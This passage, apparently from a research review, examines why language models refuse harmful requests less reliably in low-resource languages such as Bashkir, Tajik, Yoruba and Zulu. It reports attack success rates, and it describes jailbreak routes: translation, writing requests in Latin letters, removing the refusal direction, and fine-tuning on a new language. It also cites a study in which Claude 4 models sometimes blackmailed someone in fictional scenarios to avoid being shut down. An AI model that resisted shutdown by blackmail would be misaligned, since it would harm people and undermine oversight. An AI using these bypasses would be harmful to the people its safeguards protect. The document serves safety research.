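| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
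| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Compliance in Tajik was already so high that it had little room to rise. Ivanova therefore calculates the share of the remaining refusals that disappeared:

(*after* − *before*) / (1 − *before*)

This is zero for the Tajik direction used on Tajik. It is −1.3 for the Bashkir direction used on Bashkir, because removing the direction made the model refuse more often. She concludes that directions from these two languages don't reliably affect refusals in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction removed 63% of the remaining refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. The Tajik direction apparently contains a weak version of the shared direction.

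The weakness could also be partly an artefact of the method, which discards harmful requests that the model shows no sign of refusing. Few Tajik requests would remain, and an average over few examples is noisy. The Bashkir direction also most closely resembled the English direction in layers later than the one the experiment used, so some of the signal may have been in those layers.

Adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 25% to 1% in Belarusian. Since the direction was supplied from outside the model, a failure to recognise harm can't be the only reason the model still complied with about two fifths of requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Perhaps the addition was too small for these two languages, or the model has hardly learned to write refusals in them.

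The number of speakers explains little. Tajik has about eight times as many speakers as Bashkir, and more than Belarusian. Belarusian has more digital resources than the other two, and a model can also draw on Russian, which is closely related to it. Tajik is very close to Persian, but it uses the Cyrillic alphabet, so a model can't easily connect the two. This fits the explanation that poor understanding weakens refusals. Ivanova did not measure spam, so these results don't show whether it has an effect.

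### Recognised but not refused

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Ifebi and colleagues examined detecting harm separately from refusing in the three small models they had tested. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and structure, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use the model's internal state to tell the two apart in each language.

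One measure of a probe is the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one; guessing would score 50%. In 13 languages, including Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, probes scored at least 85% from the early layers onwards. In Yoruba and Zulu, scores fell almost to 50% in the late layers.

In Indonesian and Swahili, the information about harm was present, but too little of it pointed in the refusal direction. This fits a model that understands a language fairly well but has received too little safety training in it. In Yoruba and Zulu, the information about harm was itself weaker, which fits poor understanding better. More examples of refusals would probably help less in those languages, because the model would not know which requests to refuse.

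The team also compared the directions that carry information about harm in each language with those in English. The angle between them was 40° to 65° for Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and 85° to 90° for Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90° apart, so the models' representations of harm in these last five languages were almost unrelated to those in English.

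Comparing the three models gives some further support. The table shows how far apart harmful and harmless requests were along the main refusal direction, and the average attack success rate in the five low-resource languages.

| Model | Distance in English | Average distance in other languages | Ratio | Success rate in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6.1 | 3.8 | 62% | about 35% |
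| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 5.3 | 55% | about 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 0.75 | 27% | about 80% |

Attacks succeeded less often against models that better preserved the distance outside English. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two measures cover different sets of languages.

In Aya and Llama, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal (correlations of −0.79 and −0.68), but in Qwen they tended to have a stronger one (+0.53). A probe can also succeed by detecting words such as "bomb" rather than harm in general, and the model may not use the information that a probe finds.

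Contamination would not obviously lead to any of these patterns. Spam, gambling or adult text in a given language might make harm in that language easier for a model to recognise, as 4chan posts did for toxicity in small English models. Text mislabelled as Yoruba or Zulu could cause the weak signals in those languages, but only by reducing how much real Yoruba and Zulu the model learns from.

### Scripts and tokens

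Writing a request in a different alphabet is the closest thing to a test of the token explanation across languages, because it changes the tokens but not the words. Llama refused most Chinese, Korean and Hindi requests in their normal scripts, but answered at least 97% of them when Ifebi and colleagues wrote them in Latin letters. In the Latin-letter versions, the signal of harm collapsed before it could trigger a refusal.

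This shows that a model can fail to recognise harm in a language it otherwise knows well, but not that under-trained tokens cause the failure. Chinese in Latin letters consists largely of short tokens that are common in the training data, but in unfamiliar sequences, and safety training probably included few examples of refusing requests written this way. Experiments that replaced glitch tokens without changing the text isolate the effect of tokens better. They found that the replacement weakened refusals, but they didn't compare languages.

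Polluted tokens are an even less likely cause of the differences in refusals between languages, since most known polluted tokens are Chinese and OpenAI's models refuse reliably in Chinese. Yoruba and Zulu use Latin letters and spaces, so a tokenizer mostly splits them into short pieces that also occur in other languages. A direct test would split the same Yoruba or Bashkir request into tokens in several ways and check whether the model's refusals change.

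### How far safety training carries over

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. Weaker refusals in languages left out of safety training are one example of this problem.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training that carried over better. The paper studies fictional scenarios in which an AI system can, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while the scenarios involved using software tools.

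Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples, with about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised *users* facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement and worked better on a broader set of tests.

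Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of the examples can matter more than how closely they resemble the situation of interest, though the study did not compare languages. By analogy, English examples that explain why a request is harmful might protect Swahili users better than machine-translated refusals in Swahili. That would fit the surprisingly good result for Meta's chat version of Llama 2.

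Of the explanations in these studies, theirs for the misconduct comes closest to supporting the contamination explanation. They think a model tends to revert to behavior learned in pretraining where its safety training has gaps. In support of this, training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's principles reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. If the same happens in a language that safety training left out, the content of that language's web pages could affect how the model responds to harmful requests. Spam would then do the most damage in languages with little safety training, such as Khmer or Azerbaijani.

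One reason for doubt is that the documents in these experiments described how an AI system behaves, and casino pages do not. Another is that results from a different company, OpenAI, point the other way. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about badly behaved AI systems made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model's later training in reasoning. It also reports that documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems led to similar scores on more realistic tests.

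### Separating contamination from scarcity

The results so far suggest that refusals weaken in languages a model understands fairly well, such as Turkish or Hindi, because it had too little safety training in them, and in languages such as Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní because it understands them poorly. Contamination of the training data is not needed to explain these results, but none of the studies measured it.

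To separate contamination from scarcity, researchers would have to vary clean text and spam independently. Since small languages have too little clean text for this, they could make a larger language artificially scarce. Indonesian would suit the purpose because it has plenty of both good text and gambling pages. They would train four groups of models, with illustrative amounts of Indonesian as follows:

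| | 100 million tokens of clean text | 2 billion tokens of clean text |
|---|---|---|
| No spam | A | B |
| 100 million tokens of spam | C | D |

Extra English text would make up the difference in length, and everything else would be the same for all the models. Indonesian should be part of pretraining from the start, because adding it afterwards could hide the effect of the spam. Ifebi and colleagues cite work in which later training on harmless text in a new low-resource language was enough to break a model's safeguards.

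If only scarcity matters, A and C should give the same number of harmful answers in Indonesian, and more than B and D. If spam weakens refusals by itself, C should give more harmful answers than A, and D more than B. Spam could also teach the models some Indonesian, in which case C might give fewer harmful answers than A.

Training a second set of models on Indonesian refusals would test whether spam matters only where safety training has gaps. If it does, spam should do less damage in the second set. The experiment should also compare responses to requests about illegal gambling and requests about weapons, since spam would probably affect the gambling responses more.

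The test would need more requests than most existing tests contain. To detect a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 15% with 80% probability, researchers need about 680 requests for each of the two models they compare, more than twice as many as MultiJail contains. Using the same requests for both models would reduce that number somewhat. Each group should also include several models, because two training runs on identical data can produce different results.
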